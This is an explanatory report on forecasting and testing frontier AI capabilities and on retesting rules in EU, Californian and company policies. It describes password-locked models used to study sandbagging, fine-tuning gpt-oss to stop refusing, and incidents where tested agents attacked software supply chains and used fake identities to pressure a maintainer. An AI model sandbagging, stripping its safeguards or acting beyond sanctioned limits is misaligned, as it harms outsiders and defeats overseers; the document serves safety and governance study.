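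They made one forecast for a harder task, the programming benchmark APPS. The largest LLaMA 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16% of the problems. They predicted that the ability would most likely emerge at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but had no model of that size to test the prediction. On the curve they used, going from 70 to 325 billion parameters lowers the loss by only 0.15 nats. They would still count a forecast that was off by 0.1 nats as a success, but at that scale such an error corresponds to a factor of roughly two and a half in model size.

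This method estimates when a model will succeed with a short prompt, but the experiments show that someone who fine-tunes a weaker model can get the ability sooner, so it gives a regulator the later of the two dates. The method also needs suitable training examples, and a developer may be reluctant to assemble hundreds of them for a task such as making a weapon. Snell and colleagues add that fine-tuning may work less well for agents, which must combine many skills, and that the predictions may fail for models that have a different architecture or were trained by distillation.

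*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) describes an alternative that avoids the fine-tuning. Researchers give small models hints of different sizes so that some score above zero on tasks they would otherwise fail. The researchers fit one curve relating scores to both compute and hint size, then use it to predict how larger models will score without hints.

### Forecasting the gains from reinforcement learning

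Even an accurate forecast for the base model leaves out what reinforcement learning will add, and the amount of reinforcement learning can vary greatly between models. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) report in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* that OpenAI used over ten times as much reinforcement learning compute for o3 as for o1. Estimates of this compute also differ for finished models. Khatri and colleagues put it at 3.75% of pre-training compute for DeepSeek's R1-Zero, whereas Epoch AI estimated about 20%.

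Once reinforcement learning has begun, a developer can try to predict the rest of the run from the early part. Khatri and colleagues use an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R(C) is the share of attempts that succeed after C units of compute, R₀ is the share at the start, and A is the ceiling the share approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. In an invented example, a model starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 60%, and reaches the halfway point after 10,000 chip-hours, with B equal to 1. The curve gives 40% at 10,000 chip-hours, 53% at 50,000 and 56% at 100,000.

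The researchers held back 1,000 mathematics problems from the training set and tested the model on them every 100 steps, with 16 attempts at each. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of training for an 8-billion-parameter model, then continued training to 100,000. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, they fitted it to the first 16,000 chip-hours and continued to 45,000. In both cases, later scores closely followed the prediction. When they repeated a smaller run three times, their estimates of the ceiling varied by about 2 percentage points either way.

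This is good evidence that a stable run keeps following its curve, but it is less impressive as a forecast of capability. The developer had to complete a third to a half of the run first, and in the invented example the second half adds only 3 points, so a forecast of no change would be nearly right. Each curve also applies to only one training recipe. In one comparison, using more precise numbers in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Allowing longer answers slowed progress at first but raised final scores, so an early comparison would have favoured the wrong setting.

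Khatri and colleagues forecast performance on problems like those in the training data. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tried the same approach on other kinds of tasks. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, and a second copy on mathematics and code. They fitted curves to the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. The predictions held up for mathematics and for the average over all benchmarks, but were much less reliable for coding and planning.

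Cheng and colleagues also compared the S-shaped curve with a simpler law, in which every doubling of compute adds the same number of points. The two were almost identical over the first 200 steps, so a developer could not have known at that point which to trust. After that, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the simpler law, while the other model began to level off and scored lower than the simpler law predicted. The same mathematics training also moved the scores of Qwen and a Gemma model in opposite directions on many tasks outside mathematics. Forecasts are therefore weakest for abilities that the developer isn't deliberately training, which may include those that worry a regulator.

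#### Predicting from the base model

A regulator would learn more, and earlier, if a base model's loss predicted its performance after reinforcement learning. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, found that it did in a small, controlled setting. They trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human chess games, fine-tuned them to work through possible moves, and then applied reinforcement learning with chess puzzles. For a given amount of reinforcement learning, a model's pre-training loss predicted well how often it solved a puzzle on the first attempt. Models with more pre-training also improved faster. A language model with 1 billion parameters showed the same pattern after pre-training on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mathematical text.

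This is the most direct support for measuring before post-training, but the models were tiny by commercial standards. Most runs were also too short to show where performance would level off, and Shen and colleagues say a ceiling estimated from them would be unreliable. On the hardest puzzles, reinforcement learning brought out correct moves that the fine-tuned model had almost never made. As the total training budget grew, the best results came from using a larger share of it for reinforcement learning, up from 5% to 32% for a 20-million-parameter model. If large language models follow the same pattern, an early measurement will leave out a larger share of training as budgets rise.

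### Checking predictions during training

The 2024 proposal *Certified Safe* would have regulators assess the accuracy of a developer's forecasts. Under its "checkpoint capability estimation," a firm predicts its model's scores before training, and checks during the run show whether the predictions were right. Erben and colleagues mention a similar idea from a 2024 paper by Chan, in which the developer uses early test results to predict later ones, and the regulator can impose additional requirements if the predictions are poor.

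For instance, a developer might predict that its model will find 10% of the flaws in a set of programs after a quarter of the training run, 20% halfway through and 35% at the end. If the first checkpoint finds 11%, the regulator has some reason to trust the remaining predictions. If it finds 30%, the developer has underestimated the model, and the regulator could require tighter security or a pause while three-quarters of the compute is still unused.

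Such a scheme needs rules about precision, because a developer that predicts a score between 5% and 80% will nearly always be right. The developer could also train the model towards the predicted scores or have it underperform at a checkpoint. Emergence causes a different problem, because if a model scores zero at every early checkpoint, a prediction of zero will seem accurate until the ability appears. Evaluators could reduce this risk by fine-tuning each checkpoint before testing it, as Snell and colleagues did, though this makes testing more expensive and briefly delays the result.

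### Weighing early measurement against forecast error

The argument for measuring early is that some precautions have to be in place before the model is finished. Once training ends, someone could steal the complete set of parameters, and the developer's own staff can start using the model. Erben and colleagues describe notification after training as perfectly accurate but "too late for preventive governance". An early warning also lets a developer save compute by stopping sooner. In the 100-day run, halting on day 23 saves 77% of the compute, and halting on day 53 saves 47%.

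How accurate a forecast needs to be depends on the decision it informs. Suppose stronger security costs €5 million, and a developer would expect to lose €200 million if it trained a dangerous model without it. The security is worth buying if the chance that the model will be dangerous is above 5/200, or 2.5%. A forecast of 5% to 40% is vague but still justifies the purchase. To justify going without the security, a forecast would have to put the chance below 2.5%, and researchers have not demonstrated that precision for a single ability.

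Forecasts are therefore more useful as a reason to prepare than as a reason to exempt a model. Halting a training run on a forecast alone is harder to justify, because the developer could lose months of work to a false alarm. A regulator could first ask for a test of the current checkpoint, which would at least show what the model can already do.

The EU accepts forecasts as evidence that a model above the threshold should be exempt from the extra duties, though this is the purpose they suit least. The Commission can correct a mistaken forecast later, but only if someone tests the finished model and reports how it differs from the forecast.

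## Which version of the model should be tested?

Forecasts of capability are uncertain, so someone eventually has to test the trained model. By then the developer may have several versions, and the same test can give very different scores on each. A high score is fairly easy to interpret, provided the model hasn't memorised the answers. A low score may reflect a lack of ability, a refusal, a poor prompt or a missing tool, and the version tested determines which of these causes the tester can rule out.

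| Version tested | What a low score supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | The model can't yet do the task from a simple prompt | Post-training may make it able to |
| Unrestricted version | Getting past the safeguards would not be enough to do the task | Fine-tuning, better tools or more attempts might be |
| Released model with safeguards | An ordinary user is unlikely to get this help today | The model may be able to do the task and be refusing |
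| Version the tester has fine-tuned to do its best | An attacker with similar skill, data and money would probably fail | A better-equipped attacker might succeed |

A low score from the base model is the weakest evidence of the four. METR's experiments with GPT-4 showed how much a test at that stage can miss. Testing the unrestricted version rules out refusal as the explanation for a low score, and comparing it with the released model shows how much the safeguards lower the score. If the unrestricted version scores 40% and the released model 2%, the safeguards account for the 38-point difference, whereas if both score 2%, the model has little ability for the safeguards to block.

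The fine-tuned version gives the strongest evidence that a model lacks an ability when it fails, but its successes are harder to interpret because the tester may have brought out an ability the model already had or taught it a new one. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes formal definitions for distinguishing the two. The difference hardly matters if the concern is an attacker with a downloaded copy, because the attacker can do the same training.

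### Can fine-tuning recover a hidden ability?

A tester normally can't know how much an elicitation method has missed, because nobody knows the model's true ability. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, solved this by hiding abilities on purpose. They trained models to answer like a strong model when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker one otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password, and compared the result with the model's score when the password was used.

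The main experiments used models with about 7 billion parameters and four tasks: writing programs, solving competition mathematics problems, explaining the error in a faulty program, and answering multiple-choice exam questions. For most tasks, the weak answers came from Pythia-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model, so a locked model looked like a small, weak model to anyone without the password.

#### Learning from good examples

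On the tasks that call for a long answer, fine-tuning on a single good answer often recovered most of the hidden ability, and 512 examples were not much better than 4. The multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, probably because a one-letter answer gives the model less to learn from.

Fine-tuning on one category of mathematics problems also restored performance in the others, and this often worked even when the researchers had locked each category with a different password. Fine-tuning worked poorly when the examples came from a subject they had never locked.

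Elicitation fell short in two cases. When the model had to explain errors in programs, it scored well below its level with the password, however many examples the researchers used for fine-tuning. The hidden skill had come from reinforcement learning, and the reference explanations used for fine-tuning were probably a poor substitute. On other tasks, fine-tuning on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, made the locked model better than Llama 7B but often left it far below its own true level.

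This second failure affects real safety tests. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on answers from an earlier Claude model, a method that might not have brought out everything the new model could do. The problem will grow if models become better than the people who write the examples.

#### Learning from scores

When good examples are unavailable, a tester who can recognise a correct answer can use reinforcement learning instead. In one method, the researchers had the locked model make 640 attempts, fine-tuned it on the best 64, and repeated the process 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining errors. It did much worse on mathematics, where the locked model imitated a model that could solve very little.

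The starting point matters because the model trains on its own answers. If 10% of the attempts are correct, 640 attempts produce about 64 correct answers, enough to fill the training set for that round. If only 0.1% are correct, there is about a 53% chance (0.999⁶⁴⁰) that a round contains no correct answers, in which case the model trains on 64 of its own mistakes.

#### How far the result carries over

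A password is a very simple way to hide an ability, and it may be easier to undo with fine-tuning than other causes of poor performance are. To check this, the researchers trained tiny models that were locked from the start. Unlocking them took two to four times as many examples as unlocking models locked by later fine-tuning, but still few.

Other differences are harder to test. The researchers deliberately trained the strong behaviour into most of their models, so it may have been easier to bring out than an ability a model picked up by chance. A developer trying to deceive a regulator could also make its model resistant to fine-tuning, which the researchers did not try. The method measures only abilities that the right prompt could have revealed, so it misses any that tools or long further training would add. The results show that fine-tuning on good examples is a much better check for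 sandbagging than prompting alone, but failing to find an ability is convincing evidence that the model lacks it only if the tester had good examples or a model that sometimes succeeded unaided.

### Giving every model the same preparation

Regulators sometimes need to compare models, for example to decide which are among the most advanced. A comparison can mislead if one developer's training data contained many questions like those in the test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task" and argue that it may explain why some model families appear better than others. They propose fine-tuning every model on the same task-relevant data before testing it.

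Suppose models A and B take a biology test with a capability threshold of 70%. A's developer used thousands of similar questions in training, and B's developer used none. The tester then fine-tunes both on the same 5,000 practice questions and tests them again.

| Invented example | Tested as supplied | After the same fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 64% |
| Model B | 50% | 72% |

A gains little because it had already been trained on similar tasks. B gains 22 points and overtakes it. A regulator who tested the models as supplied would have found both below the threshold and wrongly paid more attention to A. A hospital that wanted to use one of the models unchanged would still be right to choose A.

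In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) fine-tuned 61 models with up to 14 billion parameters separately for each of 24 benchmarks, which produced 1,464 fine-tuned models. For each pairing of model and benchmark, they tried three training settings and kept the version that did best on a separate set of questions.

Reversals like the one in the example occurred. On NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, direct testing ranked the older and smaller Pythia-2.8B ahead of Qwen2-7B, at 31st and 40th. After fine-tuning, Qwen2-7B rose to 10th and Pythia-2.8B fell to 46th.

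To measure how well two benchmarks agreed, the researchers used Kendall's τ. If there are no ties, it is

τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A value of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means the benchmarks agree on half the pairs of models. The average rose from 0.52 in direct tests to 0.76 after fine-tuning. On average, two benchmarks therefore disagreed about 24% of model pairs before fine-tuning and 12% after, so equal preparation halved the disagreements. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

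#### What the rankings say about early measurement

These experiments also partly support measuring the base model. How well a base model predicted new text before any fine-tuning was a good guide to its rank afterwards, with an average τ of 0.78. For models that had already been trained to follow instructions, the average was 0.51. After all the models had the same fine-tuning, a single combined score accounted for 86% of the variation in results, up from 70% before it, and this score tended to rise with pre-training compute. Compute may therefore be a better proxy for what a model could do after adaptation than for what it does when first tested.

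Fine-tuning every model the same way also makes some jumps in ability look less sudden. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that most reported cases of emergence largely disappeared after this step. This agrees with Snell and colleagues, who detected an ability in weaker models with fine-tuning than with prompting.

The evidence comes mostly from multiple-choice tests and fairly small models, so it may not hold for an agent attacking a computer network. The method also needs training examples, which many new benchmarks don't provide and which a tester may be unable to collect for a dangerous task. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) partly addresses this problem by using reinforcement learning in place of a set of training examples. This approach brought the rankings on two mathematics benchmarks closer together.

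Fine-tuning models equally is also different from fine-tuning each one for maximum performance. Zhang and colleagues gave each model the same modest amount of training, which makes the comparison fair but doesn't show how capable a determined attacker could make any one of them.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI tried to find that limit before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Gpt-oss is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters, and OpenAI could not withdraw it or add safeguards later. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers of earlier open models had reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Those refusal rates give little information about a copy that someone has trained to stop refusing.

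The researchers asked how capable a skilled attacker could make the model in biology and cybersecurity, and whether it would then exceed what other models already offered. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but unable to train a comparable model from scratch. To simulate such an attack, they made one version that no longer refused requests and fine-tuned others to perform as well as possible in each field.

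They mainly compared gpt-oss with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below "High" capability in both fields. A model has "High" capability in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. For the biology tests, they used an unrestricted version of o3. They also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with human experts where they had figures.

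| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against other open models or experts |
|---|---|---|
| Practical biological knowledge that is seldom written down | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528; below experts |
| Written questions about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from the open models; above experts |
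| Troubleshooting unpublished laboratory protocols | Worse | Clearly better than the open models |
| Four outside tests by the nonprofit SecureBio | Similar on average | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Worse | No comparison |
| Attacks on simulated networks | Both 0% without hints | No comparison |

The choice of version mattered most on the written questions about biological threats. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the experts' score of about 20%. Most of the improvement in biology came from ending refusals and from web browsing. In cybersecurity, the original model had never refused, and fine-tuning made little difference. The model usually failed there because of general weaknesses, such as managing its time badly or giving up too soon, and none of the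 other methods the researchers tried added more than four percentage points.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open models but would not substantially advance them. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

#### How much the study establishes

The researchers did not fine-tune the other open models in the same way as gpt-oss, so gpt-oss looked more dangerous relative to them than it probably was. Other weaknesses tend to make the tests understate the danger. The training sets were small, the scaffolding was simple, and an attacker might gain more by adding further pre-training. The tests also used a nearly finished checkpoint, though the researchers describe its abilities as similar to those of the released model.

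METR (2025) reviewed the method before the release and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI reported adopting nine. METR judged that the company had carried out five of the six most urgent and partly addressed the sixth, a request for clear criteria for calling a model "High". OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but did not share them. Outsiders can therefore see how gpt-oss compared with o3, but not how close it came to the level that would count as dangerous. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, advise testers to agree on such thresholds when they design a test, to avoid arguing about them after the scores are known.

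METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. It removed one reference to an early draft at the company's request, but says its conclusions did not change.

### Tests with safeguards switched off

OpenAI had to plan for attackers who could alter gpt-oss freely. With a hosted model, users can't remove the safeguards, but a trusted tester can ask the developer to switch some of them off. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, does this for its hacking tests. According to its *Incident Report*, published after a test in July 2026 went wrong, AISI disables the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that detect and block misuse. It also gives the models internet access, because a human attacker would have it. OpenAI likewise describes the purpose as measuring "underlying capability".

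Switching off a classifier doesn't undo a model's refusal training. A model tested this way is therefore less restricted than the released version but not fully unrestricted, and a low score could still be partly due to refusals.

AISI has also examined GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026. That month, AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that the real targets rely on.

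Because such attacks were unsanctioned, their frequency reflects both what Astra can do and what it tends to do, unlike a usual ability score. A low figure could have meant either that Astra was unable to attack or that it kept within its limits.

OpenAI found that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. AISI's comparison with earlier OpenAI models suggests the opposite. Both findings may be correct, since the evaluations used different situations, but a reader who saw only one would be misled about how consistently Astra behaves.

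OpenAI assessed Astra's abilities separately from its safeguards. It rated the model "critical" for cybersecurity because the model could, among other things, break out of a web browser's protections and run commands on the computer. The company then set out the safeguards that a model with this ability needs, against both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself. OpenAI tested these safeguards with jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals) from earlier testing and with new automated attacks. If few of these attacks succeed, that is evidence about the safeguards and no reason to lower the rating.

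#### The danger of the test itself

AISI's test in July shows that testing models with fewer restrictions can put outsiders at risk. AISI found that in 10 of 122 runs, which covered seven models, an agent acted against real people or organisations on the internet. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

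AISI said its own choices had partly enabled this behaviour. Some prompts wrongly suggested to the agent that the task couldn't be solved within the intended limits, and nobody was monitoring the runs live. AISI has since decided to restrict internet access and add live monitoring. A full simulation avoids the danger to outsiders but may be less realistic.

### Potential capability or actual exposure?

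The main reason to test a model at its most capable is that safeguards can disappear while the ability remains. A thief who copies the parameters doesn't have to run the developer's external filters. Wallace and colleagues got gpt-oss to answer almost every unsafe request while keeping its other abilities largely intact. Once parameters are public or stolen, testing the released model's refusals no longer shows how an attacker's version will behave.

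Safeguards on a hosted model can also fail on individual requests. Suppose they block 99% of attempts to get help with a particular dangerous task. An attacker who tries 100 independent approaches has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ chance, or about 63%, of getting through at least once. How much this matters depends on what the model can do without the safeguards, which a test of the released version may not reveal.

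People who prefer to test the deployed model can reply that attempts are rarely independent and that a company can close an account long before the hundredth try. Most users never reach the unrestricted version, so regulating a hosted service as if they did could keep a useful product off the market. Gekker and colleagues warn that overly strict tests can lead to unnecessary limits on a model and make people less likely to trust a later warning. But a tester can avoid much of this harm by using the unrestricted model's score to decide how strong the safeguards must be, and then testing whether the released model's safeguards are that strong.

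The point about exposure does not apply to the developer's own staff, because they may use a model before its safeguards are in place. AISI raised this after its July test, noting that capable agents can cause harm in internal research as well as through public misuse.

A more practical objection is that fine-tuning a large model to do its best takes computing power, specialists and suitable data, and release dates leave little time for it. METR's recommendations for gpt-oss, for instance, had to be ones that OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days. Zhang and colleagues suggest that equal fine-tuning can offset some of the extra work, because one benchmark then predicts how models rank on others and a tester needs fewer of them. That helps with comparing models in general, but each dangerous ability still needs a separate test.

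#### Where the tester should stop

Testing for potential has no natural end, because the tester can always add data, tools or attempts. Wallace and colleagues estimated from their existing scores that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional hacking puzzles. An attacker privately searching public code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably couldn't. The same model would therefore pass or fail depending on which attacker the tester assumed.

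A tester can deal with this by setting the attacker's budget and skills in advance, as OpenAI did, but the result then holds only within those limits. METR notes that its review did not cover better-resourced actors, such as a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss extensively for its own purposes and then publishes the new version for others to build on.

Another way to set a limit is to measure how much a model adds to what people can already get. OpenAI gave this comparison more weight for gpt-oss than for earlier releases because it couldn't recall the model. But small increases can add up. If danger begins at a score of 60 and the best open model scores 45, five successive releases that each add 3 points will reach it. Wallace and colleagues therefore advise developers to consider the absolute level of risk as well.

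## How often should a model be tested again?

A test result applies to one version of a model, with the tools and testing methods used at the time. After a test, developers keep training their models and give them new tools, so a reassuring result from January may no longer hold in June. Some companies have promised to retest after a fixed number of months or a fixed increase in compute. European and American rules set a few deadlines, mostly around releases, but leave much of the timing to the developer.

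### One model from pre-training onwards

A rule on retesting has to define when a changed model counts as a new one. If every fine-tuned version counted as new, developers would have to notify the regulator and write new documentation for each one.

The European Commission avoids this by treating all of a developer's versions as one model, counting from the start of the large pre-training run. This includes work the developer pays others to do, but not smaller experimental runs before the large one. Changes that other companies make for themselves follow separate rules. The Commission reasons that developers compress, merge and distil models in repeated rounds, so there is no obvious point where one model ends and the next begins.

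A developer therefore can't avoid its duties by renaming a fine-tuned version. It must keep the model's documentation up to date and assess systemic risks for as long as the model is in use. But a better version of a model already above the threshold doesn't require a new notification, so the Commission may not learn of the improvement through the classification rules. The guidelines call for ongoing measures combined with more thorough ones "at regular intervals and before key decisions", but don't set the length of those intervals.

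### What the Code of Practice requires

The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets more precise rules. The chairs of the Code's drafting groups included Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake. Signing is voluntary. According to the European Commission, signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the AI Act, while other companies must argue that their own methods are adequate. For the first year, until 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office treated signatories that hadn't yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the Act.

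The Code of Practice distinguishes light tests, which can be fully automated, from full assessments. In a full assessment, the developer identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, the developer adds safeguards and starts again.

| When | What a signatory must do |
|---|---|
| Within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before release | Confirm a safety framework that includes its trigger points for light tests |
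| At each trigger point | Run light tests, and test more thoroughly if the results call for it |
| Before release | Complete a full assessment and report it to the AI Office |
| Before releasing a deliberate change that materially undermines the earlier safety argument | Complete a new full assessment and update the report |
| Every six months, for its most capable models on the market | Update the report from a new full assessment |
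| At least every 12 months after release | Review the framework itself |

The trigger points can depend on time, training compute, the stage of development, the number of people with access, inference compute or the tools available to the model. The Code gives no numbers for any of them. One company could test after every doubling of compute and another only at the end of each training stage, as long as each describes and justifies its choice.

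Changes that can require an updated report include further post-training, new tools and more inference compute. A count of training compute largely misses the last two. A developer must also update the report if a serious incident or a better testing method suggests that the earlier assessment was wrong. If the developer isn't releasing a deliberate change, it has "a reasonable amount of time" to finish the update.

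A developer can skip the six-month update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and tools haven't changed, or if the developer will release a more capable model within a month. The update is also optional for a model that meets the Code's test for being as safe as an accepted reference model.

A full assessment must leave a safety margin for improvements after the test and for abilities the testers failed to bring out. The right size for that margin depends partly on how long the developer will wait before testing again.

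### The intervals developers set for themselves

Companies had published their own testing intervals before the Code existed. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three developers' policies and found that they typically called for tests during training and both before and after deployment. Early policies set their intervals in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for gains in efficiency.

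| Policy | Retest after this growth in effective compute | Retest after this much time |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | 4 times | 3 months |
| OpenAI, 2023 | 2 times | No fixed interval |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | 6 times | 3 months of fine-tuning progress |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 4 times | 6 months of fine-tuning and other improvements |

The multiples produce very different schedules. Suppose a training run uses compute at a steady rate for 100 days and the developer tests the model on the last day. Ignoring efficiency gains, the previous test would fall on day 50 under OpenAI's multiple, day 25 under Anthropic's and day 17 under Google DeepMind's.

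*OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a summary posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that OpenAI planned to fine-tune the model for dangerous capabilities at each doubling, then test it with and without safeguards. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* argues for this shorter interval. It cites research in which in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, fully emerged over a fivefold increase in compute. Testing at every doubling would put at least two tests within that range, and testing at every fourfold increase would put at least one. With a sixfold interval, the whole change could happen between tests. However, this is only one ability, and a dangerous one might emerge faster or more slowly.

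Compute intervals were designed mainly for pre-training. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of October 2024 planned to track effective compute during pre-training and calendar time for later improvements, because the company had no good way to measure the effect of those improvements. A large enough increase in compute or enough elapsed time triggered a comprehensive test, which Anthropic aimed to finish within about a month. The officer responsible for the policy could also order a test at any time. Otherwise, the policy said, "no further testing is necessary".

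#### Why Anthropic doubled its interval

Anthropic at first promised a test every three months. In a review of the first year, it reported that it had completed its latest tests three days late, and that some had left out basic techniques such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. It extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the shorter interval had also made teams put frequent testing ahead of more thorough testing and better methods.

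This is a company's account of its own difficulties, but it shows a real drawback of frequent testing. A poor test every three months may reveal less than a good one every six. A company that chose the good test could still run less demanding automated tests in between, as the Code later required of signatories.

### A model that passes and then improves

This invented example shows what can go wrong between tests. A developer tests a model on 1 January, and it scores 40% on a set of biology tasks. The developer requires stronger safeguards at 60%, so the model passes. The staff then fine-tune it and improve its tools, which adds 4 points a month to its score.

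| Date | Score | Under the October 2024 rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | 40% | Passes the comprehensive test |
| 1 April | 52% | No test due |
| 1 June | 60% | Reaches the threshold, but no test due |
| 1 July | 64% | Six months have passed, so a new test begins |
| 1 August | 68% | The developer has the results |

After five months of fine-tuning, the model has reached the threshold, but the developer will not know for another two months. The compute trigger might not require an earlier test. If a fourfold increase in effective compute would raise the score by 25 points, a 20-point gain is equivalent to an increase of 4^(20/25), or about threefold, which is below the trigger.

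A developer can prevent this by demanding a larger margin at the first test:

margin = rate of improvement × (interval between tests + time needed for testing)

With a six-month interval and a month of testing, the margin is 4 × (6 + 1), or 28 points, so the model would pass only if it scored below 32%. With a three-month interval, the margin is 16 points and the limit is 44%. The model in the example would pass with the three-month interval but fail with the six-month one. A company that tests less often should therefore require its models to score further below the threshold.

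The weak point is the rate of improvement, which the developer has to forecast. If a new training method added 20 points in the first month, even a three-month interval would be too long. Anthropic asked its staff for informal forecasts of how further training would change the results before the next round of tests. It had once specified a sixfold buffer in effective compute but dropped the number in 2024 because testing wasn't reliable enough to support a precise figure.

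Under the Code of Practice, the developer's January report must list the foreseeable conditions under which its safety argument would fail. If one of them is a biology score above 50%, the developer must complete a full assessment before it releases the April version. If the report contains only vague conditions, the developer has to judge for itself when the gains have become material. If it keeps the new versions in-house, there is no release date to serve as a deadline.

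### The policies in force in 2026

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and dropped the fourfold trigger. Version 3.4, in force since July, instead requires a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report includes test results and an assessment of the overall risk, and covers all the company's models that were public on a date no more than 30 days before publication. Anthropic doesn't have to publish a report for every new model.

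Anthropic must produce a separate analysis between reports in two cases. The first is when it publicly releases a model it considers significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already publicly analysed. The second is when it finds that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or of automating research, in which case it has 30 days to publish the analysis.

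This is better for the model in the example in one respect, because Anthropic would compare each new version with the models it had already analysed, so five small gains would count together. But the policy doesn't define "significantly" with a number, and a developer and an outsider could reasonably disagree about whether 20 points is enough. The six-month limit is now only a deadline for publishing reports.

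The consequences of a bad result have changed too. Under the 2024 policy, Anthropic had to strengthen its safeguards if it couldn't show that a model was well below a threshold. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis of the rewritten policy, notes that Anthropic can now report that it considers the risk across the industry unacceptably high and still decide to proceed. By contrast, signatories of the Code have promised to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they have found its systemic risks acceptable, although they write the criteria themselves.

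OpenAI (2026) published a *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May to explain how its practices fit the new laws, and said its older Preparedness Framework was still the foundation. The risk process described in the *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models deployed externally, and covers internal models only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around human oversight.

### New, modified and internal models in American law

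California's SB 53 ties retesting to releases instead of a fixed interval. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The largest developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments in the report. The law doesn't define "substantially modified", but each large developer must explain in its published framework how it decides whether a change qualifies, and must review the framework every year.

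This gives developers a lot of discretion. In the earlier example, a company whose framework required a new report after a fourfold increase in effective compute could release the improved biology model without one, because the gain was only about threefold. A company whose framework required a report after a 10-point rise on any dangerous-capability test would have to file one. Outsiders can at least read the frameworks and compare them.

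Internal use doesn't count as release, and California has separate rules for it. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they set. They must also explain how they review risks before using a model extensively inside the company.

| Event | Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
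|---|---|---|
| Release of a new model | Full assessment beforehand | Transparency report by the time of release |
| Release of a changed model | Full assessment beforehand if the change materially undermines the safety argument | New report if the model is "substantially modified" |
| Internal use only | Light tests at the developer's trigger points | Regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk |

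New York's amended RAISE Act has largely the same triggers as California's law. Both states mainly require disclosure, so they depend on developers to choose good tests and run them at the right time. The EU is stricter about timing, since a signatory of the Code must finish its assessment before a materially changed model reaches customers.

### Is testing at release too late?

A test just before release protects customers, but a model can cause harm earlier. During reinforcement learning, a model may have internet access or run its own programs, and staff may already be using it. OpenAI reported that in 2026, agents it was still training or evaluating reached computer systems outside the company. A rule that required testing only at release would not have covered those agents.

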